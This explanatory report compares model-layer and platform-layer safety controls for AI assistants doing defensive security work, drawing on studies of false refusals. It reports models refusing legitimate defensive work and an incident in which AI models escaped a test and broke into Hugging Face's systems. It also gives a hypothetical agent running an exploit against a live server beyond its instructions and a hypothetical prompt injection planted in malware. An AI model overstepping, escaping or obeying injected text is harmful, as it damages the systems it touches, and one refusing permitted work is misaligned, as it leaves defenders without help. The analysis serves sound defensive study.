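# Where to place safety controls for AI assistants doing defensive security work: in the model or in the platform

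## What defensive security work asks of an AI assistant, and where controls can sit

Defensive security means protecting computer systems from intruders. Defenders watch for break-ins, look for weak points before attackers find them, and repair the damage when an attack succeeds. They increasingly hand parts of this work to AI assistants built on large language models. Many of these assistants work as agents, which are models that pursue a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or a shell (a command line for controlling a computer).

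An assistant that is good at defensive security work can also help an attacker. Its developer can address this risk broadly in two places, the model and the platform. Model-layer controls limit what the model will say or attempt. Platform-layer controls leave the model itself unchanged and limit who can use it, what they receive from it and what it can do. Developers generally combine the two, so the disagreement is mostly about which to rely on more.

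### What defenders do

Much of the work starts with logs, the records computers keep of who signed in, which programs ran and which machines exchanged data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) that suspicious events are usually so numerous that organizations need software to reduce them to a number people can review. Many of these events are harmless. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in its *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), gives the example of an administrator using remote-control tools to install updates, which can look much like an intrusion.

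When the logs lead to a suspicious program, the analyst has to take it apart to learn what it does, which outside machines it contacts and how it survives a restart. Malware, in one of the definitions NIST collects, is software or firmware intended to carry out an unauthorized process that harms a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Analysts often run the program in a sandbox, which NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox* describes as a restricted environment where a program can reach only authorized resources. CISA advises against sending samples to public analysis services because the attacker may notice, which is one reason to want a capable assistant in-house.

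Other work concerns attacks that have not happened yet. Vulnerability triage means ranking known flaws by how urgently they need repair. Exploit validation means testing whether an attacker could use a given flaw. CISA's glossary *Explore Terms* defines an exploit as a technique to breach a system's security in violation of security policy. Defenders run exploits against their own systems before a repair to see whether the flaw is reachable, and afterwards to see whether the repair holds. Hardening means closing unused services and tightening permissions so that the next attack fails. Incident response begins when an attack has succeeded. Responders establish how the intruder got in and what they reached, then shut them out.

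Much of this work is dual-use, meaning the same task serves defence or attack depending on who does it and against which system. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), Linder, Segal and colleagues, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, show how gradually requests can progress from harmless to harmful. The first request is to scan a private codebase for syntax errors, which doesn't help an attacker. The next is to scan it for common security flaws, then to write an exploit for each flaw found, and finally to search the internet for vulnerable targets and attack them. A defender has honest reasons to request the scans and the exploits, and may want to run the exploits on their own servers, but an attacker who had stolen the codebase would word those requests the same way.

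The software itself doesn't settle the matter either. *What is Malware?*, by a malware analyst, argues that whether a program counts as malware depends less on its capabilities than on how an attacker uses it. CISA also warns that intruders, once inside, often use the operating system's own utilities to blend in. Context can still affect the risk, however. Linder and colleagues compare two nearly identical requests for help making a script start automatically, one on Windows and one on a Cisco network device. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same category. The researchers rate the Windows request as lower risk because administrators do this often and antivirus software would probably catch abuse, while the Cisco request is rarer and its target has weaker detection.

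### One incident, three requests

Suppose that an intruder has broken into a hospital's network. The hospital's incident responder, who has full authority to investigate and repair, gives an agent three jobs:

1. Decode the malware captured from a workstation.
2. Reproduce the exploit that the intruder used, to learn which servers are vulnerable.
3. Remove the intruder's foothold from the live machines.

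The decoding job produces only text describing what the program does. An attacker could learn something from that description, but someone would still have to act on it.

Reproducing the exploit creates dangerous code. With small changes, code that breaks into the hospital's unpatched server will break into other people's unpatched servers of the same kind, and it still works after the conversation ends. Developers are especially cautious about such requests. OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard release refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, which are written to show that a flaw is real.

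Removing the foothold requires making changes to systems. The measures that SecurityWeek lists for containing and clearing an intrusion include isolating machines, blocking access, changing passwords and reinstalling systems from a clean image. Advice on how to do these things is mostly harmless, but doing them to the wrong machine, such as a server that nurses need for patient records, is dangerous. For this reason, Linder and colleagues suggest that refusal policies could separate assistance from execution, so that an organization might permit the advice but prohibit the action. Removal also shares vocabulary with attack, because the agent must discuss the scheduled tasks and system settings that keep the foothold running, and an attacker must discuss them to plant one.

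### Five places for a control

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, concludes in its survey of safety measures that filtering dual-use material out of a model's training data would severely degrade the model for legitimate security work. The five controls below therefore assume that the model has learned this material. The table lists the controls roughly in the order in which the responder's request would reach them.

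| Control | Layer | What it decides | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Platform | Who may use the model, and on what terms | The AI provider; the hospital, for its own staff |
| Request screening | Model | Whether a request or a response gets through a separate filter | The AI provider |
| Trained refusal | Model | Whether the model itself agrees to the task | The developer, through training |
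| Output limits | Platform | Which artifact reaches the user | Whoever builds the product: the provider or a security vendor |
| Action controls | Platform | What the agent can touch, and whose approval it needs | Whoever runs the machines and accounts that the agent uses |

Besides admitting or excluding users, a provider can set up access tiers, which reduce model-layer controls for users whose identity and work it has checked. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how GPT-5.5 responds at two access levels to the same request for a working exploit of a published flaw. The model warns or refuses a user with an ordinary account but gives a verified defender the exploit with instructions. An access tier is a platform-layer control that works by loosening model-layer controls, so the two approaches are not fully separate in practice.

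Request screening relies on classifiers, which are programs that sort input into categories, here roughly "allow" and "block". A classifier may itself be a language model. In a trained refusal, the model declines because of how its developer trained it, without a separate filter. Users can sometimes tell the two apart. In OpenAI's demonstration, the classifier's block appears as a notice that the chat was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk, while the model's own refusal reads like an ordinary reply and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions.

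This report counts screening by safety classifiers as a model-layer control because it interrupts the model. A responder who asks a question gets a block instead of an answer, regardless of their authority over the hospital's machines. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of how it prepared that model for release, lists "system level safety classifiers" alongside the refusals trained into the model, though "system level" could be mistaken for the platform.

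With an output limit, the user receives only a fixed type of output, such as a patch, and cannot prompt the model directly. The hospital would submit its software and get back a repair, while any exploit the model wrote in the process would stay inside the product. OpenAI's Codex Security is close to this design. It tests suspected flaws in isolated environments and, according to OpenAI, proposes patches for people to review. But OpenAI also offers it as a plug-in for Codex, its general coding agent, which users can prompt freely.

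Action controls sit outside the model and limit what an agent can do. They include sandboxes, permissions, network rules, and human review of a command before it runs. The hospital might let the agent read every log but require the responder's approval before it deletes anything. The Frontier Model Forum groups sandboxes and permissions with checks on users under "access control". It is safer to treat them separately, because checks on users restrict people, while sandboxes and permissions restrict the agent.

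Platform controls also depend on who runs the platform. If the agent runs on the AI provider's servers, the provider builds the sandbox and can enforce it against the customer. If it runs on the hospital's machines with the hospital's passwords, the hospital sets the limits and can lift them. Whoever runs the model has the most control when it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. The download includes the trained refusals but not the developer's screening and access control, so whoever runs the model supplies any other controls.

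Some controls fit more than one of these categories. For Astra, OpenAI runs a monitor whose classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorized behaviour. In ChatGPT or Codex, the monitor may pause the task so the user can review the action, which resembles review before execution. When software calls the model directly, the task stops instead, which is closer to screening.

### Four sources of harm

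A control can only be judged against a particular danger, and at least four dangers differ enough to need separate treatment. OpenAI distinguishes malicious users from a model that takes unauthorized actions with no malicious person involved. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra also reports separately on hostile instructions hidden in what the model reads, and on destructive actions such as data loss. Honest mistakes are another danger.

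Suppose the user is malicious, such as a criminal gang that opens an account and asks for an exploit. A sandbox on the customer's own machines doesn't help, because the gang is the customer and can remove the sandbox's restrictions at any time. A sandbox on the provider's servers stops the agent from attacking anyone directly, but the gang can still copy any exploit shown on the screen. Refusals, screening, access control and output limits are at least directed at the malicious user.

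**An agent may exceed its instructions.** The responder tells the agent to try the exploit on a test copy of a server, but the copy is incomplete, so the agent tries the live server instead. Access control would not prevent this, no matter how strict, because the provider is right about who the responder is. A network rule that blocks the agent from reaching the live server would prevent it. The Frontier Model Forum likewise considers sandboxes and permissions especially relevant to autonomous or misaligned behaviour.

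Hostile text can deceive an agent, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. Suppose the malware's author has planted a sentence in the program, addressed to any AI tool that examines it, stating that a certain scheduled task is a hospital backup job and must stay. The agent reads the sentence while decoding the file and leaves the task, which is the attacker's foothold, in place. A filter that checks only the responder's request would miss this because the request is legitimate. Tight permissions would limit the damage a deceived agent could do, but they would not correct its false report.

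**An honest mistake.** The agent, or the responder, mistakes the hospital's own remote-control software for the intruder's and removes it from forty machines. This differs from exceeding instructions because the agent stays within its authority but is wrong about a fact. Training a model to refuse malicious requests does not prevent this. Permissions may not help much either, because the job requires the power to delete programs from those machines. Having a colleague who knows the software review the list of planned removals beforehand would probably help.

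### Two kinds of error

Any of the five controls can fail in two ways. A false refusal is a refusal or block of legitimate, authorized work. Fortune (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which someone asks Astra to help find and patch a vulnerability, and the model mistakes the request for an attack and refuses. Missed misuse is a harmful request or action that a control lets through, including harmful actions an agent takes without anyone misusing it. Linder and colleagues find both failures in current refusal mechanisms, which they call over-restrictive towards benign defensive work and under-inclusive towards attackers who disguise their intent.

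For a given classifier, reducing false positives usually increases false negatives, and vice versa. Defenders face the same tradeoff with their own alarms, which NIST tells them to tune until both error rates are acceptable. Tuning is harder because attackers are rare. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 security requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter stops 95 malicious requests and misses 5, but it also blocks 999 legitimate ones, about ten for every malicious request stopped. If the provider reported only the 95% catch rate, the figure would be accurate but would not show how the filter affects legitimate users.

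Action controls also produce both errors. If a permission rule stops the agent from deleting the intruder's files after the responder has ordered the deletion, that is a false refusal, even though the model did not refuse. But the hospital wrote the rule and can change it during an incident. When the provider's filter blocks the exploit request, the responder can only rephrase it, apply for a higher access tier or use another model.

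## Interrupting the model: trained refusals and request screening

When an assistant declines to reproduce an intruder's exploit, a hospital's incident responder may not know whether the model was trained to refuse or separate software screened out the request. The difference affects how the developer can lift the restriction. A trained refusal is part of the model's parameters, so the developer generally has to train the model again to remove it. The developer can adjust screening software, or switch it off for one customer, without changing the model.

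### How developers train a model to refuse

Developers typically start from a written policy. According to Linder and colleagues, developers then derive examples from the policy, some written by people and some synthetic, and train the model to refuse the malicious ones. Developers train screening classifiers in much the same way. If the policy is vague about a task, the examples determine how the model treats it.

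OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) outlines such a policy for the model family that includes GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship before Astra. The policy permits security education, debugging, automating a company's security operations, and human-led searches for vulnerabilities. It prohibits malicious work such as developing advanced malware, but also some research that honest people do, including long autonomous hunts for vulnerabilities and chained exploits against other people's live systems. A responder can therefore ask about one suspicious function, but might not be allowed to leave an agent searching a whole codebase overnight.

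Because the model learns from examples, its refusals can depend on wording that has little to do with the danger. Linder and colleagues tested three leading models with a request to use supplied cloud credentials to find files that probably held passwords, copy them elsewhere and delete the audit logs. All three complied, but they refused when the researchers added an openly malicious preamble to the same request. An attacker can avoid this refusal by leaving out the preamble. OpenAI says it trains GPT-5.6 to refuse even when users disguise their intent or attempt a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards.

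### How screening works

OpenAI screens GPT-5.6 conversations in two stages. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns cybersecurity or biology. Nearly everything the hospital's responder writes would probably count. Flagged content then goes to a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. It classifies the response using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk. OpenAI deliberately makes this filter stricter than the model's training. For users outside OpenAI's access programme, the filter also restricts large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of chained exploits.

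Classifiers also monitor Sol's activations while it writes. These are the numbers a neural network computes as it produces each piece of text. If the pattern suggests that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses delivery to the user while a separate check examines the text. The answer then resumes or stops. This can catch a harmful answer to a question that looked innocent. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ.

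In OpenAI's tests, the complete system flagged 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity examples, compared with 94.8% in biology. OpenAI built the test from difficult cases, including borderline ones from real traffic, so the system may do better on ordinary misuse. The published monitor results show only the share of harmful material caught, not how much harmless work the same settings block.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also uses classifiers that can block a request or stop an answer partway through. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, which is a problem for analysts who need the model to examine captured malware.

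### What follows a block

OpenAI's May 2026 comparison of access levels used a request for a proof of concept, with documentation, for a published flaw in React Server Components, software for building websites. On an ordinary GPT-5.5 account, the screening notice suggested rephrasing the request or applying for verified access. When the model itself declined, the help it offered included a version scanner, rules for finding attacks in logs, and a document explaining the flaw and its repair without the exploit details.

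That partial answer would help the hospital, since a version scanner could find the servers running the affected software. But the scanner could not replace the exploit for testing those servers.

The verified user's exploit came with a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. The user then asked to run the exploit against a live address. The verified user's model declined and offered a plan limited to systems the organization owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive, built the tool for attacking the live target and tried it on a local test service. OpenAI chose which answers to display, so they show the kinds of response but not how often each occurs.

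A blocked request may also go to a less capable model. When Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers flag a request to Claude Opus 5 or 5.5, Anthropic's apps can rerun it on the older Opus 4.8 and label the answer as coming from that model. Users can turn this off, in which case the conversation pauses. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may block the request too. OpenAI also offers a retry on a weaker model. The switch is meant to give attackers less help, but it also gives defenders less, which matters most on difficult jobs.

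Blocks are harder to handle when software calls the model directly. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers using Anthropic's models, explains that a blocked request returns the status code for success, with "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. A program that checks only for error codes would miss the block. A block can also arrive in the middle of a tool call and leave a fragment that the program can't read. Resending the request to the same model triggers another block, because the flagged text is still in the conversation.

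Suppose the hospital's agent has removed the intruder's foothold from twenty of forty machines when a classifier blocks its next step. Unless the agent's developers have set up a fallback for the blocked step, the work may stop with twenty machines still compromised. The intruder may also have noticed the clean-up by then.

### What Anthropic blocks and what it leaves open

In July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model should block. The list sorts cybersecurity work into four categories, two of which Fable 5 blocks outright.

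Prohibited use covers work that Anthropic thinks helps attackers far more than defenders, or that could do severe harm. Examples include ransomware, sabotage of physical equipment, malware development, and data theft. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading detection, but blocks them because they are common in real attacks.

High-risk dual use covers dangerous tasks that are part of security professionals' daily work, such as exploit development and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). Anthropic says legitimate and harmful use in this category differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* explains that verification can lift blocks on high-risk dual-use work but not on prohibited use.

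Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as a precaution. Searches for harder-to-find vulnerabilities count as high-risk. Because the boundary depends on what other widely available models can find, it should move whenever a competitor releases a better model.

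Benign use includes log analysis, incident response, patching and reverse engineering of malware. The classifiers aren't supposed to block any of this, though Anthropic accepts that they sometimes will. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed the following as open to all users of its generally available models:

- reviewing code for security
- threat modelling, which means working out how someone might attack a system
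- patching known problems
- finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code
- triaging security alerts

On the same October page, Anthropic warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation. In July, it had classed malware analysis as benign for Fable 5. The policy may have changed, since the October page also covers newer models, or the classifiers may block work that Anthropic doesn't intend to block. A user couldn't tell the difference. The hospital's responder could expect help with logs and alerts and would probably be blocked on the exploit, but might or might not get help decoding the malware.

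### Which mechanism caused the refusals in OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) reports a test that helps separate the effects of trained refusals from those of request screening. OpenAI measured how often its models responded to advanced requests, such as developing exploit chains, bypassing authentication and gaining higher privileges. One of the configurations tested was a version of Sol without screening that OpenAI offers to approved defenders.

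| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with screening | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without screening | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Sol completed 3 of every 200 requests with screening and 4 without it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and trained to refuse less, completed 190 of every 200. Training therefore accounts for nearly all of Sol's refusals on this set, and a provider that only switches off its filter for a verified user will leave those refusals in place.

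Sol declined almost all of these requests by itself, so removing the filter could make little difference. The filter might still have blocked most of them if it had been screening a more willing model. OpenAI could test this by running GPT-5.6-Cyber behind the ordinary screening, but it doesn't report doing so.

The result also calls for caution because OpenAI designed and ran the test, and published it in a post announcing the model that scored highest. The post doesn't give the number of requests, so the half-point difference may rest on very few of them. The requests are at the offensive end of security work. In one published example, the user asks for a tool that gets around the password protection on a Mac and decrypts browser cookies, without mentioning permission. Results on such requests are weak evidence about log analysis or patching. OpenAI says in the same post that its screening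 can block legitimate defensive work, and it recommends the version without screening as the starting point for most approved defenders, so screening presumably matters more for their everyday tasks than it did in this test.

The test also counts responses but doesn't measure their quality. On a separate OpenAI test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than Sol, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports.

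### Judging a request by its content

Both mechanisms need a policy on what to block. Linder and colleagues propose basing it on the technical content of a request and ignoring the stated purpose, since attackers can lie about that. Their security experts wrote benign, dual-use and malicious requests, labelled them, and looked for pairs that had the same labels but seemed to deserve different treatment. They revised the labels after each round and ended up with five properties:

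- **Offensive action contribution** is the share of an attack that the model would carry out by complying.
- **Offensive risk** is the expected harm if the user is an attacker, including how far the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.
- **Technical complexity** is the level of expertise in the response, from that of a non-expert to that of someone with ten or more years in security.
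- **Defensive benefit** is how much the response could improve the security of the user or their organization.
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users** is how often honest users would make such a request.

Contribution and complexity indicate how much the response improves an attacker's chances, and offensive risk indicates how much harm a successful attack would do. Defensive benefit and frequency estimate the value to defenders. Complexity also adds to that value, because a less experienced defender could not do a difficult task alone.

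The ratings below apply the framework to the hospital's three requests. They are illustrative and do not come from Linder and colleagues. They assume that the exploit targets one published flaw and that the agent removes the foothold itself.

| Property | Decode the malware | Reproduce the exploit | Remove the foothold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Minimal | Meaningful | Minimal |
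| Offensive risk | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Technical complexity | Practitioner | Practitioner | Practitioner |
| Defensive benefit | Significant | Moderate | Moderate |
| Expected frequency | Quite common | Occasional | Occasional |

Linder and colleagues don't recommend a particular policy, but they give examples. The strictest allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Under these ratings, it would allow the decoding but refuse both the exploit and the removal, so the hospital would learn what the malware does but get no help removing it. The researchers call this policy certain to be overly restrictive. Their most permissive example allows combinations of risk and benefit very close to the ratings for the exploit and the removal.

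The removal also exposes a gap in the framework, which does not yet distinguish assistance from execution. Written instructions for deleting the foothold would therefore receive the same labels as an agent deleting it directly. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on judgment. They describe estimates of legitimate frequency as highly subjective, and their experts disagreed, for example, about how much skill it takes to extract data from a Windows password database. The framework makes a policy easier to inspect and argue about, but people still have to choose the ratings and thresholds.

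### How rare attackers affect the error rate

Even with a sensible policy, false refusals can far outnumber correct blocks, as in the earlier example of 100,000 requests. When malicious requests are rare, the share of blocks that are correct depends mostly on how often screening blocks legitimate requests. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious, and its screening catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It correctly blocks 950 requests and misses 50, but it also blocks 19,980 of the 999,000 legitimate requests. Only 4.5% of its 20,930 blocks are correct.

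In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *r* the share of malicious requests caught, and *f* the share of legitimate requests wrongly blocked, then:

share of blocks that are correct = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is small, the result depends mostly on *f*. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Case | Correct blocks | Misses | False refusals | Share of blocks that are correct |
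|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 950 | 50 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| Screening catches 99% | 990 | 10 | 19,980 | 4.7% |
| Screening wrongly blocks 0.2% | 950 | 50 | 1,998 | 32.2% |
| Screening wrongly blocks 0.02% | 950 | 50 | about 200 | 82.6% |

These inputs are invented, and a real provider's figures could be quite different. A low share of correct blocks may also be acceptable if each miss could be disastrous and each false refusal delays a user by a minute. But the average can hide a concentration of false refusals in one group of users. Suppose only 50,000 of the million requests concern security, and these include all the malicious requests and all the false refusals. The provider's overall rate of wrongful blocks is still 2%, but about 41% of legitimate security requests are wrongly blocked.

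### Whether better classifiers would remove the problem

One could object that this arithmetic only describes a mediocre classifier. The table partly supports the objection, since cutting the wrongful block rate from 2% to 0.02% makes most blocks correct. Review in stages can also help. Suppose a slower model rechecks every block in the original example, keeps 95% of the correct ones and reverses 90% of the false ones. False refusals would fall from 19,980 to 1,998, but misses would rise by about 48.

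Evidence from biology also suggests that developers can greatly reduce false refusals, although it concerns trained refusals and not screening. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 refused 30.4% of a set of benign biology requests, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the rate of unsafe responses to the most severe requests rose from 3.9% to 5.7%.

Cybersecurity requests may be harder to screen accurately than those in some other areas. Anthropic reports that, as of September 2026, its false positive rates were lowest for biology, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and the development of frontier language models, a group that does not include cybersecurity.

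A developer can also use a better classifier to catch more misuse rather than to reduce false refusals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately blocks requests that are likely benign, because this "safety margin" makes it less likely that a harmful request gets through. For Fable 5, the company made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

Events in June 2026 pushed Anthropic toward stricter request screening. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code demonstrating an exploit. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more benign requests during routine coding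 and debugging. Anthropic also says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, though it had an interest in playing down the bypass. If it is right, ordinary programmers face more false refusals in order to stop something attackers could do with other tools.

More fundamentally, the text of a request may not contain the information needed to judge it. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 malicious requests are worded exactly like 4,000 legitimate ones. No classifier that reads only the text can separate them. Blocking them all would refuse 4,000 legitimate requests, and allowing them all would let through 400 malicious ones. More context can help, and Anthropic says it is starting to consider signals of how trustworthy an account is. But a provider that does this is checking the person as well as the request, which is a form of access control.

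Providers can also look for patterns across many requests. Linder and colleagues consider this necessary because an attacker can divide an attack into steps that each look harmless. OpenAI already runs automated checks across conversations to detect such attacks. These should catch some attackers that a check on single requests would miss. They will be less effective at telling penetration testers from intruders, because the two can make very similar series of requests and the conversations may not show whether the target's owner gave permission.

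## What false refusals cost defenders

Telling a model that the work is authorized may not prevent a refusal. In data from a US student competition, models refused requests that mentioned authorization almost twice as often as other requests. The competition data includes detailed figures on false refusals, but only for models released in 2024. Evidence about newer models includes accounts from companies whose requests were blocked while they were responding to an attack. These accounts are more informative about the harm a refusal causes than about how often refusals happen.

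### Refusals at a student competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams run live computer systems while professional testers attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,390 conversations from the competition, each with one prompt and one reply. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. They count every refusal as false because the competition authorizes students to defend their systems.

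The study covers Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Together they refused 291 requests.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
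| Log analysis | 0% |

The researchers argue that models refuse defensive tasks most when the language resembles that of an attack. That fits refusals of malware analysis, but it's a strange explanation for refusals of hardening tasks, which are mostly configuration work.

The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained at least one of eleven words common in attacks, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and 11.2% of prompts that contained none. They also refused more often when a prompt contained a sign of authorization, such as a mention of the competition or of being on the defending "blue team" (21.8%, compared with 11.6% for prompts without one). They refused 50.0% of prompts that contained both an attack word and a sign of authorization.

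The researchers tested whether mentioning authorization affected refusals by having a language model rewrite prompts without it. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In their published example, the user asked for a program that tries default passwords on every web application in a network, for a competition try-out, and Llama refused. The rewritten prompt described a "challenge" meant to improve the users' skills, and Llama gave an outline. The example also shows that students sometimes asked for tools that would suit an attacker.

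Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations for why mentioning authorization raises the refusal rate. A justification may mark the request as sensitive, or the models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, since attackers often pose as security researchers. Neither explanation would justify the increase. If models ignored stated purposes, as Linder and colleagues propose, mentioning authorization would not change the refusal rate.

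### How reliable the figures are

The researchers counted refusals by searching the replies for set phrases. Some of these, such as "I'm unable to", are reasonable signs of a refusal, but "potentially malicious", "potentially dangerous" and "could be used for" are not. A model could explain a captured program in full, call it potentially malicious and still be counted as refusing. This may have inflated the refusal rates for malware analysis and hardening in particular, because good answers to those requests often use such phrases.

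Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand. The software had labelled 50% of them as refusals, while the researchers, by majority vote, labelled 35%. The two sets of labels agreed on 80% of the replies. Those percentages imply that the software wrongly flagged 35 replies and missed 5 refusals. The researchers conclude that their published refusal rates are upper bounds.

That conclusion may be wrong for the overall rate. The paper describes the 200 replies as a random sample, but half of them were flagged, while the software flagged only 12.2% of all replies. The sample probably included extra flagged replies. If so, and if its error rates apply to all the replies, the refusals the software missed among the many unflagged replies would roughly offset its false alarms, leaving the overall rate near 12%. The rates for individual tasks are less certain, because the errors may not be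 spread evenly.

It is also unclear how many vague, unhelpful answers the study captures. The paper includes them in the 12.2%, but Campbell's (2026) summary for Scale AI's website, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and says that unhelpful answers are additional. The phrases listed in the paper would miss most answers that are merely vague.

Some of the most striking comparisons are based on few prompts. Judging by the percentages, only about 120 prompts contained any of the eleven attack words, and the models refused about 36 of them. The other 255 or so refusals were of prompts with none of those words. The 50% refusal rate for prompts with both an attack word and a sign of authorization comes from about ten prompts.

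Attack words therefore can't account for most of the refusals. The researchers' own analysis supports this. They trained classifiers to predict refusals and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only whether a prompt contained attack words or signs of authorization scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers, scored 0.827. The models seem to have responded more to the general subject of a request than to particular words.

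The comparisons are also largely observational. Students who write "exploit" are often asking for something different from students who don't, although the paper calls prompts with and without attack words "semantically equivalent". The rewriting experiment comes closer to isolating a cause, but the fall from 21.8% to 13.7% represents only about ten prompts. The paper describes rewriting prompts that the models had refused, but doesn't mention resubmitting them unchanged as a control. Replies vary between runs, so the models might have answered some of these prompts without the rewriting.

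Apart from any errors in the figures, the models tested are two years old. The method also relies on the wording of replies, so it mostly measures trained refusals and provides little information about the classifiers that providers now run alongside their models. OpenAI's August 2026 test covered newer models, but its requests were much more attack-oriented, so its very high refusal rates are not comparable with these figures.

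The paper's methods section includes a plan to correlate each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but neither the results nor the appendix reports the correlation. That correlation would have been weak evidence on whether refusals hurt the defence.

### Two companies blocked during an attack

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its production systems. OpenAI later traced the attack to its own models, which had escaped from a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to study a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. It wanted to reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

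The investigators first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. In Scale AI's data, log analysis was the one task with no recorded refusals. But filters that check everything a model reads have far more to react to in a request with thousands of real attack commands and exploit payloads than in a student's question about a log.

Hugging Face then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Some responders would want that even if no provider had blocked them.

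The disclosure doesn't name the providers. It attributes the blocks to "safety guardrails" without saying whether these were trained refusals or request screening. It also refers to models and providers in the plural, but *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) mentions only a single unnamed model from a leading US company.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that responders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious payloads or that get responders' accounts flagged. A flagged account could affect a company's other work with the same provider. Delangue has an interest in this argument because his business depends on open models. His company's disclosure is more restrained and says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

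OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding tool, reported similar trouble in October 2026. Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026) reports that an intruder got into an old system and reached keys stored there by 1.4% of the users of OpenCode Console, its paid service. The keys give access to AI models from other companies, and some users found hundreds of dollars in charges they had not made.

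Infobae reports that, according to posts by OpenCode co-founder Dax Raad, attackers had tried to get in for 48 hours without a break while the team kept defensive AI agents running. When the team asked models to analyse the malicious code, he said, the models refused because the code set off their safety filters. OpenCode's statement of 17 October, reproduced in Semana's *Hackeo a una herramienta de IA habría generado cobros* (2026), covers the breach but not the refusals.

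The problem ended when OpenCode gained access to Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme that gives verified defenders less restricted models. Raad credited the programme with improving the investigation, according to UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. His reported remarks don't include which models refused or how long the team went without help.

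Two cases are too few to show how common the problem is, and a company whose AI tools worked normally during an intrusion has little reason to post about it. But both cases involve material that incident responders handle routinely, so other organizations have probably had the same problem without reporting it.

### Lost time

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, uses the term "safety penalty" for the friction that safeguards add to legitimate security work. After each refusal, an analyst has to do the work by hand while an attacker may still be active.

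Cisco Talos says that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay in its account and emphasizes how fast the analysis was. Both could be right, since the switch may have slowed the team down but still left the analysis much faster than a manual investigation.

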